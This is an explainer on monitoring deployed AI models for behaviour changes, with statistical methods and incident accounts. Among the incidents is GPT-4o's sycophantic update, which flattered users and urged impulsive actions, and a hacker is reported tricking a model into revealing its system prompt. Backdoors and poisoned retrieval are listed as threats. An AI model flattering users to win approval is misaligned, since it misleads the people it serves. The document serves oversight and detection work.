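# Monitoring deployed AI models for sudden behaviour changes and manipulation

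## What does it mean for a deployed model to behave consistently?

Behavioural monitoring means checking a deployed AI model's inputs and outputs to see whether it still behaves as it did when somebody last examined it. It applies to classifiers, which sort inputs into categories such as "fraud" and "not fraud", and to large language models, which write text. The people who need it are operators, meaning anyone who runs a model in a service or builds a service on a model that someone else hosts. The provider is the company that hosts the model, and an endpoint is the network address for sending requests to a named model.

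An operator who rents a model usually cannot look inside it. The provider can retrain the model, compress it, move it to other machines or rewrite the system prompt (the standing instructions placed before the user's text) without changing the model's address or name. An intruder or a malicious employee can do the same. Often the operator's only evidence is that the answers look different, but a language model's answers vary a little each time anyway. Operators therefore need to define what counts as the same behaviour before they can look for a change.

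### A stable distribution of outputs

A deployed model behaves consistently when its distribution of outputs for a given input, meaning the set of possible outputs and the probability of each, stays the same over time. Individual answers can still differ. Suppose customers ask a shop's chatbot "Can I return shoes after 30 days?" a hundred times, and it explains the policy 95 times and asks for an order number five times. If the split next week is 70 to 30, the chatbot has changed, even though both kinds of answer occurred before and both may be acceptable.

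Leshin, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity*, define an endpoint as stable if the distribution of its responses stays the same under fixed prompts and fixed visible settings. Let P(y | x, s) be the probability of output y given input x and settings s. A model behaves consistently between two occasions if P(y | x, s) is the same on both, for every x. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, treat two services as equivalent only if their response distributions match on all prompts. No tester can send all prompts, so every real test checks a sample and misses any change confined to the rest. This makes a backdoor (hidden behaviour that appears only when a particular input pattern is present) hard to detect. For a classifier whose labels involve no randomness, behaving consistently means giving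 each input the same label on both occasions.

Consistent behaviour does not mean the answers are right. Two models can both average 50% on ten tasks over repeated runs, even if one always solves the same five and fails the rest, while the other has an even chance on every task in every run. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes such models with a score of (2p − 1)² per task, averaged over tasks, where p is the share of repeated runs that succeed. The first model scores 1, as would a model that fails every task on every run, and the second scores 0.

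Rabanser and colleagues ran 15 models five times per task on two benchmarks for agents (models that act through software tools). Consistency was low throughout, and smaller models often matched or beat larger ones. With only five runs, the score slightly overstates the consistency of erratic models, since an agent with a 50% chance of success on each run would average 0.2 instead of 0. The models' true consistency is therefore, if anything, lower than reported.

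A model can also become less accurate over time while behaving consistently, for example if it keeps quoting last year's tax rate after the rate has changed. An update that corrects the rate improves accuracy, but it is still a behavioural shift, meaning a change in how the model answers the same inputs, and it may break software that expected the old wording.

Uptime is an even weaker guide. An endpoint can respond quickly, return no errors and pass every health check while its formatting or tool use drifts enough to break downstream programs, as Leshin and colleagues point out. An operator who misses a change may also keep relying on outdated test results. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026) argue in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* that test results support a claim only about the exact configuration tested. Once a prompt, model, tool or workflow changes, the old safety and quality results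 may no longer apply.

### Three comparisons

Operators cannot directly observe the distribution of a model's outputs. They see individual outputs, which are evidence of consistency or change only when compared with other outputs. All behavioural monitoring therefore compares outputs from similar inputs, different times, or different environments.

A deployed model should give equivalent answers to similar inputs, such as "Cancel my subscription" and "end my plan", an example from Rabanser and colleagues. They divide a model's accuracy on reworded instructions by its accuracy on the originals, and they found that models that handled broken tools well could still do worse when instructions were reworded. This comparison requires no data from past use, so an operator can make it on the first day of deployment.

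Checking whether a model's behaviour has changed over time requires a baseline, a record of how it behaved earlier. The cleanest way to get one is to send the model probes, fixed test inputs repeated on a schedule.

An environment is a setting in which a model runs, such as a test system, a region, a type of chip or a provider. If two environments are supposed to run the same model, their answers to the same inputs should have the same distribution. The operator needs a good reason to expect the distributions to match, because a European server with a different system prompt from the American one ought to give different answers.

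A model that behaves consistently on one comparison may not do so on the others. It can answer a paraphrased question differently from the original, and do so in the same way every day for a year. Its outputs can also match across two regions because both received the same bad update.

### What can change, and why

A model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, are only part of what determines an answer. Around them sits the serving stack: the software, hardware, routing and settings that turn weights into output. Many services also feed the model documents fetched by a search system, and put filters before or after it. The table gives, for each component, one plausible change of each origin. (Temperature, in the fifth row, controls how random a language model's choice of words is.)

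| Component | Authorised update | Fault | Manipulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Provider trains the model further on new data | Server loads an old or damaged file | Insider plants a backdoor |
| System prompt | Operator rewrites the instructions | Bad release deletes half of them | Rogue employee inserts a political line |
| Retrieved documents | Operator refreshes the document store | Search index fails and returns nothing | Attacker slips in a poisoned page |
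| Filters | Provider tightens a rule on medical advice | Filter crashes and lets everything through | Intruder switches a rule off |
| Sampling settings | Provider lowers the default temperature | Release script drops the operator's settings | Insider raises the temperature to spoil the answers |
| Numerical precision | Provider announces a compressed version | One server loads the compressed copy by mistake | Reseller charges for the full model and serves the compressed one |
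| Hardware | Provider moves to newer chips | Machine fails and traffic moves to another type | Attacker corrupts the memory that holds the weights |
| Routing | Provider sends short questions to a smaller model | Stale rule keeps sending requests to a retired version | Intruder redirects requests to another model |

Manipulation here means a deliberate, unauthorised attempt to change what a model outputs. Changes in output may look much the same whatever caused them. Chauvin and colleagues mention three occasions in 2025 when an altered system prompt reached users of Grok, the chatbot on the platform X. Two were blamed on rogue employees and one on a bad update. They don't try to distinguish causes in their method, because they argue that any systematic difference can hurt the people who depend on the service. It seems right to detect a change first and then investigate its cause.

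The table leaves out input shifts, which are changes in the inputs a model receives from its users. An input shift can change the output statistics even if the model stays the same. Suppose a chatbot refuses 1% of billing questions and 20% of medical ones. If 5% of its questions are medical and the rest are about billing, the overall refusal rate is 0.95 × 1% + 0.05 × 20% = 1.95%. If a flu season raises the medical share to 25%, the rate almost triples, to 0.75 × 1% + 0.25 × 20% = 5.75%.

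Missing a real change in behaviour is worse than raising a false alarm. If the flu season ends and the medical share falls back to 5%, but a faulty update raises refusals of billing questions from 1% to 5% in the same week, the overall rate is 0.95 × 5% + 0.05 × 20%, which is 5.75% again. A dashboard that tracks only the overall rate shows no change, even though the model now refuses billing questions five times as often. In general, P(y) = Σ P(x) P(y | x), summed over inputs x. Input shift changes P(x), behavioural shift changes P(y | x), and operators cannot tell the two apart from P(y) alone. They therefore either hold the inputs fixed, with probes, or compare similar requests within each category.

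### Why the same request gets different answers

Even with fixed inputs and an untouched model, outputs vary. Part of this is intentional. A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. For each token i in its vocabulary it computes a score z_i, the logit, and the serving software turns the scores into probabilities:

p_i = exp(z_i/T) / Σ_j exp(z_j/T)

T is the temperature. If the vocabulary has only two tokens, "yes" with logit 2 and "no" with logit 1, the probability of "yes" at T = 1 is e²/(e² + e¹), or about 0.73. Roughly 270 of a thousand identical requests will therefore get "no". The probability of "yes" rises to 0.88 at T = 0.5 and falls to 0.62 at T = 2. The formula is undefined at T = 0, so the software takes the token with the highest logit, which is called greedy decoding.

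A token's logprob is the logarithm of its probability at T = 1, so "yes" has a logprob of −0.31 and "no" has −1.31. Some providers return logprobs along with the text, and they carry much more information than the text does. If the probability of "yes" fell from 0.73 to 0.70, an operator counting answers would need thousands of them to be confident of the drop. Logprobs also fluctuate, as Chauvin and colleagues found when they sent the single letter "x" to OpenAI's GPT-4.1 over two weeks and the values varied around their averages. Without that fluctuation, the logprob would show the drop at once.

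This variation comes from rounding. Computers store most numbers to a limited number of digits, so the order in which they add numbers can change the result. With three significant digits, 1000 + 4 rounds to 1000, and adding another 4 gives 1000 again. Adding the two fours first gives 1000 + 8, which rounds to 1010. A model performs vast numbers of such sums for every token.

A common explanation for why the order changes from one request to the next is that a graphics chip runs many threads in parallel and they finish in unpredictable order. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) give this explanation in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) calls it incomplete, following *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, an analysis that the AI company Thinking Machines Lab published in September 2025. That analysis starts from the fact that the same matrix multiplication, repeated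 a thousand times on the same chip, gives the same bits every time, even though its threads run in parallel.

Servers process requests in batches, and the batch size varies with how busy the server is. The kernels (the small programs that do the arithmetic on the chip) split up their sums differently for small and large batches, because different splits are faster. The same question sent at noon and at midnight can therefore be processed in batches of different sizes, which changes the order of addition and slightly changes the logits.

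Usually that makes no difference, because the top token leads by a wide margin. Yuan and colleagues give an example where the margin was narrower and the top token changed. In one run, the model gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%. In another run, at the same point, "have" led by 46.65% to 46.64%, so greedy decoding chose "have" instead. After that, the answers diverge because each new token depends on all the previous ones. In *LLM-42*, Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026) ran 350 requests to an 8-billion-parameter Llama model one at a time, then again under load. The paired answers typically matched for hundreds of tokens before the first difference, but most hardly matched at all after it.

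At temperature 0, a small numerical error can change which token is chosen when the top two are nearly tied, and at higher temperatures such errors still change the token probabilities. With two candidate tokens at T = 1, a small error δ in the gap between their logits changes a token's probability p by about p(1 − p)δ, which is 0.25δ when p is 0.5 and 0.01δ when p is 0.99. The measurements in *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) fit this pattern, with negligible variation for probabilities near 0 or 1 and significant variation between about 0.2 and 0.8.

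Thinking Machines Lab measured the effect by asking Qwen3-235B, a large open-weight model, to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0, generating 1,000 tokens each time. The model produced 80 distinct completions, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 continued that Feynman was born in "Queens, New York" and eight wrote "New York City". When the lab used batch-invariant kernels, which add each request's numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, all 1,000 completions were identical. The test covered only one prompt and one model, so the figure of 80 does not generalise, but the before-and-after comparison is strong evidence that the order of addition caused the differences.

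Batch invariance means that a request gets the same output whatever other requests share its batch and wherever it sits among them. *CoRun* (2026) notes that this is stricter than repeatability at one fixed batch size. It also slows inference. In Thinking Machines Lab's test on a smaller model, a job that took 26 seconds by default took 55 with batch-invariant kernels and 42 after some tuning. The open-source serving programs vLLM and SGLang have since added deterministic modes, and LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes SGLang's. Gond and colleagues found that when one request in a batch of eleven needed determinism, the throughput of the whole batch fell by 56%.

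Making a model's output deterministic now slows it down less. In *Detent*, Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026) found that existing deterministic modes took 1.67 to 10.3 times the normal time per token, while their own method, which fixes only the few choices that depend on the batch, took 1.04 to 1.17 times. They also found that, without either, a change in load alone altered SGLang's answers on 33 of 1,319 school-level maths problems (2.5%).

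Would cheap determinism make monitoring trivial? For an operator who controls the whole serving stack it would help a great deal, since any differing bit would then mean that something had changed. But the guarantee holds only for a fixed deployment. Across 12 combinations of chip type, chip count and batch size, Yuan and colleagues found that one small reasoning model's accuracy on a competition maths test had a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points with 16-bit arithmetic, and none with the slower 32-bit kind. (On a larger set of 500 problems the 16-bit figure was about 1 point.)

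Customers of a hosted model don't choose the chips or kernels it runs on, and with reasoning models they often can't set the temperature either. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026), which argues against determinism as a goal, reports that OpenAI warns users that identical requests may get slightly different outputs. Customers therefore can't tell whether the model's behaviour has changed just by checking whether an output has changed.

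### How much difference is too much

Hypothesis testing is a standard way to check whether the difference between two sets of outputs exceeds ordinary variation. It starts from a null hypothesis, the assumption that nothing has changed and both sets come from the same distribution. The p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the null hypothesis is true.

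Suppose an operator sends a model one borderline question ten times on Monday and gets no refusals, then ten times on Tuesday and gets five. If the model's behaviour didn't change, the five refusals were equally likely to fall anywhere among the twenty answers. There are 15,504 ways to place them. In 252 of these, all five fall on Tuesday. In another 252, all five fall on Monday, and these count too because the split is equally uneven. The p-value is therefore 504/15,504, or about 0.03. An operator who had decided beforehand to raise an alarm below 0.05 would raise one. With four refusals on Tuesday instead of five, the p-value would be about 0.09, and the operator would not raise an alarm.

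A p-value of 0.03 does not mean there is a 3% chance that the model is unchanged, because that chance also depends on how often models change, which the twenty answers don't measure.

The threshold limits the false-alarm rate, which is how often a test reports a change when there is none. At a threshold of 0.05, the rate is at most one in twenty, so a test that runs every hour could produce up to 1.2 false alarms a day on average. Power is how often the test reports a change of a given size when there is one. The ten-answer test has low power. If the model went from never refusing to refusing half the time, the test would catch the change 62% of the time. If it went from never refusing to refusing one time in five, the test would catch the change only 3% of the time. With a hundred answers on each day instead of ten, the test would almost always catch that smaller change. When a monitor reports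 no change, the model may therefore be stable, or the monitor may be using too few probes to detect a change.

The calculation also assumes that nothing differs between Monday and Tuesday except possibly the model. If Monday was a holiday and Tuesday was busy, the batches differed, and the distributions differed slightly too. A baseline should cover both busy and quiet hours, or the test will mistake the normal differences between them for a change to the model. Where to set the threshold is then a practical matter. Pan and colleagues tie the choice of method to the consequences of false alarms and delayed detection, which are very different for a chatbot that recommends films and a classifier that blocks payments.

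## What have sudden changes in deployed models looked like?

Most public knowledge of sudden changes in deployed models comes from the companies responsible for those models. Since 2025 xAI, OpenAI and Anthropic have each explained how a model, or the software around it, went wrong. Outsiders can verify little of what the companies report, but the companies give dates and mechanisms, and admit mistakes they could have kept quiet.

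### Grok's altered prompts

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, makes Grok. In February 2025 several users of X noticed a new line in Grok's system prompt, which xAI left open for anyone to read. It was an instruction to "ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation". According to Nolan (2025), in *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results*, xAI's co-founder Igor Babuschkin said that an employee had added the line without asking anyone, and that the company removed it as soon as people pointed it out. Nolan gives no start time, so it isn't clear how long the line was live.

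Babuschkin argued that the system was working as it should, because the prompt was public. He had a point, since users found the change and its cause at the same time. But xAI's internal checks had not stopped one employee from rewriting the instructions, and they did not prevent a similar change three months later.

At 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May, someone at xAI changed the prompt of the Grok bot that replies to posts on X. The bot began answering unrelated questions with remarks about "white genocide" in South Africa. Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* reports that one person who asked about a baseball player's salary got a discussion of the subject and of an anti-apartheid song. Jen Golbeck, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, tested the bot by asking "is this true?" about a photo from a dog show, and it replied on the same topic.

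Golbeck told the Associated Press, in a story carried by Newsday (2025), that somebody had clearly hard-coded the response, because chatbot answers normally vary and these made nearly identical points whatever the question. In the notation of the previous section, P(y | x) had almost stopped depending on x. She was broadly right, as xAI later said that an employee had bypassed its code review and directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. But nobody could tell from the answers alone whether anyone had authorised the edit, and the investor Paul Graham thought they looked like a bug from a recent patch.

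Grok's replies about "white genocide" stopped within a few hours, but xAI took nearly two days to explain them. The company promised to publish Grok's prompts on the code-sharing site GitHub and to stop employees from changing them without review. It also promised a round-the-clock team to deal with bad answers that its automated systems missed, according to Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*.

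The third incident began at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July, when xAI updated some code upstream of the Grok bot. The update mistakenly added discarded instructions to the prompt. Grok posted praise for Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI says its staff saw the bad replies the next morning, and it took the bot offline that afternoon, 16 hours after the update. The company normally tests both the language model and the finished bot before a release, but those tests evidently didn't catch a change in the code that connects them.

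The cause at first seemed to be a line that xAI had added to Grok's system prompt the previous weekend, telling it not to shy away from "politically incorrect" claims (Michigan Public, *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'*, 2025). xAI removed that line on the same day it took the bot offline. Musk then said that Grok had been too compliant with its users. xAI did not blame the old instructions until that Friday, in a statement quoted at length in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025).

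xAI had found the cause by ablation, which means removing or altering parts of a system to see which of them matter. Three lines turned out to be responsible. One told Grok not to be afraid of offending people who are politically correct, and the other two told it to match the tone of the post and reply like a human. Together they led the bot to echo whatever extremist views were already in the thread.

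In February, users had correctly identified the cause by reading Grok's open prompt. In July, the prompt contained a plausible cause, but xAI said the real one was other code that added text before the prompt reached the model. xAI deleted the old instructions, replayed the posts that had triggered the behaviour, and said it had added monitoring and pre-release checks. Office of Senator Hickenlooper's *Task Force Letter to xAI re Grok Antisemitism* (2025), from a group of US lawmakers, asks which of the checks announced in May the company had put in place.

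### GPT-4o's flattering update

In April 2025, OpenAI deliberately released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT after training and testing it. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* puts ChatGPT's weekly users at 500 million. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an episode that lasted about five days. The rollout of the new version started on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. OpenAI watched early usage and user feedback over the weekend, and by Sunday it had concluded that the model was misbehaving. It changed the system prompt that night as a stopgap. On Monday it began restoring the old version, which took about 24 hours.

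Before the launch, OpenAI had run its standard tests of maths, coding, chat and personality, and the results generally looked good. It had also run an A/B test, in which a small share of users get the new version and the company compares their reactions with everyone else's. Those users seemed to like it. None of OpenAI's deployment tests measured sycophancy, and although some expert testers said that the model "felt" slightly off, the company went ahead because the test results were positive.

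The A/B test was also poorly suited to catching this fault. It relied partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and people often give a thumbs-up to flattery. OpenAI had just added the same ratings to the model's training as a reward signal, so a model that had learned to please people would tend to do well in both training and the test.

A monitor that compared old and new answers would probably have reported a behavioural shift on the first day. OpenAI would have learned little from this, since the update was supposed to change the model's personality. The company lacked a behaviour score (a number computed from an output) for sycophancy, which could have shown that the change went in the wrong direction. OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests to its deployment process and treat behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a launch. It had not announced this update, and it promised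 to announce even subtle ones in future.

VentureBeat (2025) describes widespread complaints from users before the rollback. Fortune (2025) reported that one person looking for the cause, a hacker known as Pliny the Liberator, claimed to have tricked the model into revealing its system prompt and compared it with the prompt used after the rollback. But OpenAI had rewritten the prompt on Sunday night to reduce the flattery, so the differences he found may have been part of the fix. In its early assessment, OpenAI attributed the sycophancy to several training changes that had each looked beneficial alone but together weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check.

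### Three faults at once in Claude

In early August 2025, users of Anthropic's Claude models began to complain that the answers had got worse. Anthropic couldn't at first distinguish these complaints from the usual ones. By late August they were so frequent and persistent that the company investigated, and it found three unrelated faults. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) is the most detailed account of such a failure that any of these companies has published.

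| Fault | Models | Began | Ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Some requests went to the wrong servers | Sonnet 4 | 5 August | Fix started 4 September, complete on Anthropic's own service by 16 September |
| Servers gave unlikely tokens a high probability | Opus 4.1, Opus 4, Sonnet 4 | 25 August | 28 August for the Opus models, 2 September for Sonnet 4 |
| Servers lost the most probable token | Haiku 3.5 for certain, Opus 3 and Sonnet 4 possibly | 25 or 26 August (Anthropic gives both dates) | 4 September for Haiku 3.5, 12 September for Opus 3 |

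The first fault was in Anthropic's routing system, which sent some ordinary short requests to servers set up for an upcoming version of Sonnet 4 that could take in a million tokens at once. At first this affected about 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. On 29 August a routine change to load balancing, the way a service spreads traffic over its servers, sent many more short requests to those servers. In the worst hour, on 31 August, the share reached 16%.

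Routing was also "sticky", so if a user's first message went to the wrong server, their follow-ups probably did too. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, during the period had at least one message misrouted. Misrouting was much rarer for customers who used Claude through other companies' clouds, peaking at 0.18% of requests on Amazon Bedrock and staying below 0.0004% on Google's Vertex AI.

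A benchmark would struggle to detect a fault like this. Suppose a model answers 80% of test questions correctly on the right servers and 60% on the wrong ones. If 0.8% of requests go to the wrong servers, the average score falls by 0.16 percentage points, and even at 16% it falls by only 3.2 points. On a test of 1,000 questions, with an 80% chance of success on each, the difference between two runs has a standard error of about 1.8 points from chance alone, so the smaller drop would be invisible and the larger one could easily be mistaken for chance variation.

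The second fault came from a wrong setting on the servers that use TPUs, Google's AI chips. A feature meant to speed up the model occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that should almost never appear. Some people who asked questions in English got Thai or Chinese characters in the middle of the answer, and some programmers got code with obvious syntax errors.

The third fault was in the step where a server finds the most probable candidates before picking the next token. Claude's models are spread over many chips, which makes an exact search slow, so Anthropic used a faster method called approximate top-k. This method was supposed to make mistakes only among the least likely tokens, where they hardly matter.

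In December 2024 Anthropic noticed that its TPU servers sometimes dropped the most probable token at temperature 0. Parts of the calculation used 16-bit numbers and other parts used 32-bit numbers, so they could rank different tokens as most probable. Engineers added a workaround. In August 2025 they fixed the underlying precision problem and removed the workaround, which they thought was no longer needed. But the workaround had also been hiding a second bug, which made approximate top-k return completely wrong results for certain batch sizes and model configurations.

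Unlike ordinary rounding differences, this bug could change the answer even when the top two tokens had very different probabilities. If a model gives "Paris" a probability of 0.98 and "Lyon" 0.01, and the server drops "Paris" from the list, the model answers "Lyon". The bug also appeared or disappeared depending on which operations ran before or after it and whether the engineers had their debugging tools switched on, so the same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next.

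All three faults were active at once in the last days of August. Each had different symptoms and affected different models and platforms at different rates, so one user could accurately report a terrible week with Sonnet 4 while another saw nothing wrong. The overlap also made before-and-after comparisons harder to interpret, because users could still see bad answers after Anthropic had fixed one fault. When complaints jumped on 29 August, Anthropic didn't immediately connect them to the load-balancing change, which had seemed routine.

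Anthropic's usual checks were benchmarks, safety evaluations, spot checks by engineers, and "canary" releases, which send a change to a small group first. These checks missed the damage partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake and can still answer a test question correctly. Privacy rules also limited which conversations engineers could read, which made it harder to reproduce the problems users reported.

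The company replaced approximate top-k with the exact method and added a test for unexpected characters. It also developed evaluations that better distinguish working versions from broken ones, and said it would run evaluations continuously on its production systems. Running them in production matters most for the routing fault, because a test sent directly to a healthy server won't detect that customers' requests are going to the wrong one.

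### Claude Code in spring 2026

Anthropic had a similar problem the following spring. Users complained about Claude Code for six weeks, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026), and there were again three causes. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces all three to the product built around the model. This time, the model weights and the API (the interface other companies' software uses to send requests to Claude) had not changed.

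On 4 March Anthropic lowered the default amount of reasoning from high to medium, because long reasoning sometimes made the program appear frozen. In its tests, the medium setting had given slightly worse results and much shorter waits. Anthropic explained the change in a dialog box, but users disliked the lower setting, and the company reversed the change on 7 April.

The second change, on 26 March, affected sessions that had been idle for more than an hour. To save money and time, Claude Code was supposed to clear the model's old reasoning once, when the user came back. Because of a bug, it also cleared the reasoning on every later turn. Claude kept working with less and less record of why it had made its earlier choices, and users found it forgetful and repetitive.

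This bug got past human and automated code reviews, several kinds of software test, and Anthropic's own employees, who use Claude Code daily. Two unrelated experiments made it hard to reproduce. One ran only inside the company. The other changed how the program displayed reasoning, which suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions. Anthropic took more than a week to find and confirm the cause, and released the fix on 10 April.

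Six days later the company added a line to the system prompt to make a new model, Opus 4.7, less wordy. The line limited Claude to 25 words between tool calls and, for most tasks, 100 words in its final answer. Several weeks of testing had shown no harm. Anthropic later removed lines from the prompt one by one and ran a wider set of tests, and one test showed a 3% drop. The company took the line out on 20 April.

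Probes sent directly to Claude's API that spring would have found no fault, because the API was working normally. Even inside Claude Code, a probe that asked one new question would have missed the second fault, which appeared only after an hour of inactivity. A probe has to follow the same path as the users whose experience it is meant to represent, which can include periods of inactivity.

Anthropic said that more of its staff would use the exact public version of Claude Code, and that it would run a broad set of tests on each model for every change to the system prompt. It also said it would gradually roll out changes that might make the model less capable. Fortune (2026) reported that the company rejected suggestions that it had not been open about the problems. Anthropic had announced the first change at the time, but it gave the full explanation seven weeks later.

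### An earlier dispute over GPT-4

People argued about whether hosted models had got worse well before these post-mortems. In 2023 Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou published *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, which compared the March and June versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. They wrote that performance on some tasks had become "substantially worse over time", as quoted in Futurism's *Model Behavior*.

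*ChatGPT Ain't What It Used to Be*, a news summary of research, reports mixed changes in GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 between March and June. GPT-4 gave helpful replies to only 5% of a set of sensitive questions in June, down from March, while GPT-3.5 rose from 2% to 8%. Code from both models ran less often in June, though the researchers did not check whether it did the right thing. Both models did slightly better on visual puzzles.

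The most dramatic result was in mathematics, where GPT-4 seemed to have lost the ability to recognise prime numbers. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, found that all 500 numbers in the test were prime. TechTalks' *The truth about ChatGPT's degrading capabilities* (2023) explains that the March version almost always guessed "prime" and the June version almost always guessed "composite". On this test, that gave the March version nearly full marks and the June version nearly none. When Narayanan and Kapoor tried 500 composite numbers, the decline disappeared.

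Normal Tech's *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* argued that the paper's readers had confused behaviour with capability. It said that a model gains its capabilities in its initial training, which is so expensive that companies don't repeat it, and that later, cheaper training changes how the model responds to particular prompts. In a talk that October, Narayanan and Kapoor (2023) said they had found no evidence of lost capability, but that users might need slightly different prompts to get the same results. Zou himself told Scientific American, in *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*, that it was very hard to say in general whether either model was getting better or worse.

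The objection seems correct, but the change could still have caused problems for anyone whose software depended on the old answers. The prime-number test also shows why tracking accuracy alone can miss a sudden change. If the test had used 500 primes and 500 composites, both versions would have scored about 50%, even though the model had reversed nearly all its answers. Counting how often it said "prime" would have exposed the reversal.

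### Who noticed, and how they found the cause

Users reported the problem first in most of these incidents, with two partial exceptions. xAI says its own staff spotted the bad replies in July 2025, but Grok had already been posting them publicly for hours. OpenAI's expert testers had doubts about GPT-4o before anyone else could use it. The record probably overrepresents problems that users found first, because a company has little reason to publish a post-mortem when its monitoring catches a fault before customers do. The record is also incomplete, since outside researchers have found changes that no provider announced.

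Obvious problems ended much sooner than subtle ones. Grok's remarks about South Africa stopped within hours and its praise for Hitler within a day, because anyone could see that something was wrong. GPT-4o's flattery lasted for days. The routing fault in Sonnet 4, which at first affected fewer than 1% of requests, lasted about six weeks. Statistical monitoring is most useful for faults like this one, which are too slight or too scattered for any single user to recognise.

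People could rarely identify the cause from the answers alone. Golbeck came closest, because Grok's replies in May were so uniform that a planted instruction was the obvious explanation. In other cases, people had to read the prompt, remove parts of it and test again, or undo a change and see whether the complaints stopped. Most of these methods require access that customers don't have. Even with a provider's access, the cause can stay uncertain. Anthropic could not reproduce the top-k bug on Sonnet 4, for example, and rolled back the change there as a precaution.

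## Does the model treat similar inputs alike?

The companies in the last section could compare a faulty model with its earlier versions. Comparing a model's answers to similar inputs requires neither earlier versions nor knowledge of the right answers.

### Metamorphic tests

A metamorphic test changes an input in a way that should have a known effect on the output, runs the model on both versions, and checks for that effect. Often the output should stay the same, as when a complaint classifier is given "the parcel came late" instead of "the delivery was late". In other tests the output should change. Adding "not" to a statement should reverse a true-or-false verdict, and putting a review's adjectives in capitals should make its sentiment stronger.

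Cho, Ruberto and Terragni (2025), in *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing*, write each such rule as an implication:

R_i(x₁, x₂) ⇒ R_o(f(x₁), f(x₂))

Here f is the model, R_i is the relation between the two inputs, and R_o is the relation that should then hold between the outputs. The model violates the rule if R_i holds and R_o doesn't. In one test, GPT-4 had to decide whether one sentence followed from another. It answered "neutral" to the original and "entailment" to a paraphrase. At least one answer had to be wrong, and nobody had to label either input to find this out.

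Cho and colleagues collected 191 rules from earlier research, automated 36 of them, and ran about 560,000 tests on GPT-4, Llama 3.1 and a smaller open model, Hermes 2. The average violation rate was 18%, with GPT-4 lowest at 14%. Rates for individual rules ranged from almost zero to 80%. The worst results came from swapping the two entities in a one-way relation, such as employer and employee, which should have made the model give the opposite relation.

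Many violations are false alarms. When Cho and colleagues checked 937 of them by hand, only about 60% were real faults. *From Untestable to Testable* (2026), a later account from the same research group, attributes the false alarms to the ambiguity of language, which makes it hard to guarantee that a rewritten sentence keeps its meaning. Passing a test is also weak evidence, because in about 27% of the tests the model satisfied the rule even though its answer to the original input was wrong.

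False alarms matter less if the operator only wants to detect a change. If the operator uses the same pairs each time, the bad paraphrases among them add about the same number of violations to every test, so they are unlikely to explain a rise in the violation rate from 18% to 30%.

### The flip rate and its noise floor

The flip rate is the share of pairs in which the two answers differ. It is easy to compute and easy to misread, because a language model can also disagree with itself when nothing about the input has changed. Suppose a model says "yes" to a question 90% of the time. If an operator asks the question twice, the chance of "yes" then "no" is 0.9 × 0.1, and the chance of "no" then "yes" is the same, so the answers differ in 2(0.9)(0.1) = 18% of repeated pairs. An 18% flip rate between two paraphrases of that question would therefore show no sensitivity to wording at all. (The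 18% average in the metamorphic tests is a coincidence. Cho and colleagues concluded that run-to-run flakiness was not a major concern there.)

Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Instability Floors*, call this background rate the instability floor and work out how it combines with a real effect. If the model says "yes" with probability p to one wording and q to the other, the expected flip rate is

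p(1 − q) + q(1 − p) = ½[2p(1 − p) + 2q(1 − q)] + (p − q)²

The first term on the right is the average of the two floors, and the second is the square of the real effect. Squaring makes the effect look small. If rewording lowers the chance of "yes" from 90% to 70%, the expected flip rate is 34%, of which 30 percentage points are noise and only 4 come from the rewording.

Subtracting only the original wording's floor can give a worse error. Suppose a rewording raises the chance of "yes" from 60% to 90%. The expected flip rate is 42%, but the original's floor is 48%, so answers would differ less often between the two wordings than between repeats of the original, despite the 30-point change in the chance of "yes".

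It is better to check whether answers change mostly in one direction. If an operator asks each of two wordings a hundred times and gets 90 "yes" answers to one and 70 to the other, that is strong evidence that the wording has an effect. For many different questions with one answer to each version, the operator can use McNemar's test, which ignores the pairs that agree and checks whether the rest lean one way. *The Paradox of Robustness* (2026) varied the narrative content of cases that language models had to approve or deny, and 194 of 6,734 pairs of decisions flipped. Of these, 106 went from approval to denial and 88 went the other way. If both directions were equally likely, a split at least that uneven would occur about a fifth of the time, so the test gives no real evidence that the narratives pushed decisions in one direction. But the test would miss narratives that made some cases more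 likely to be approved and others less likely, because those effects cancel out.

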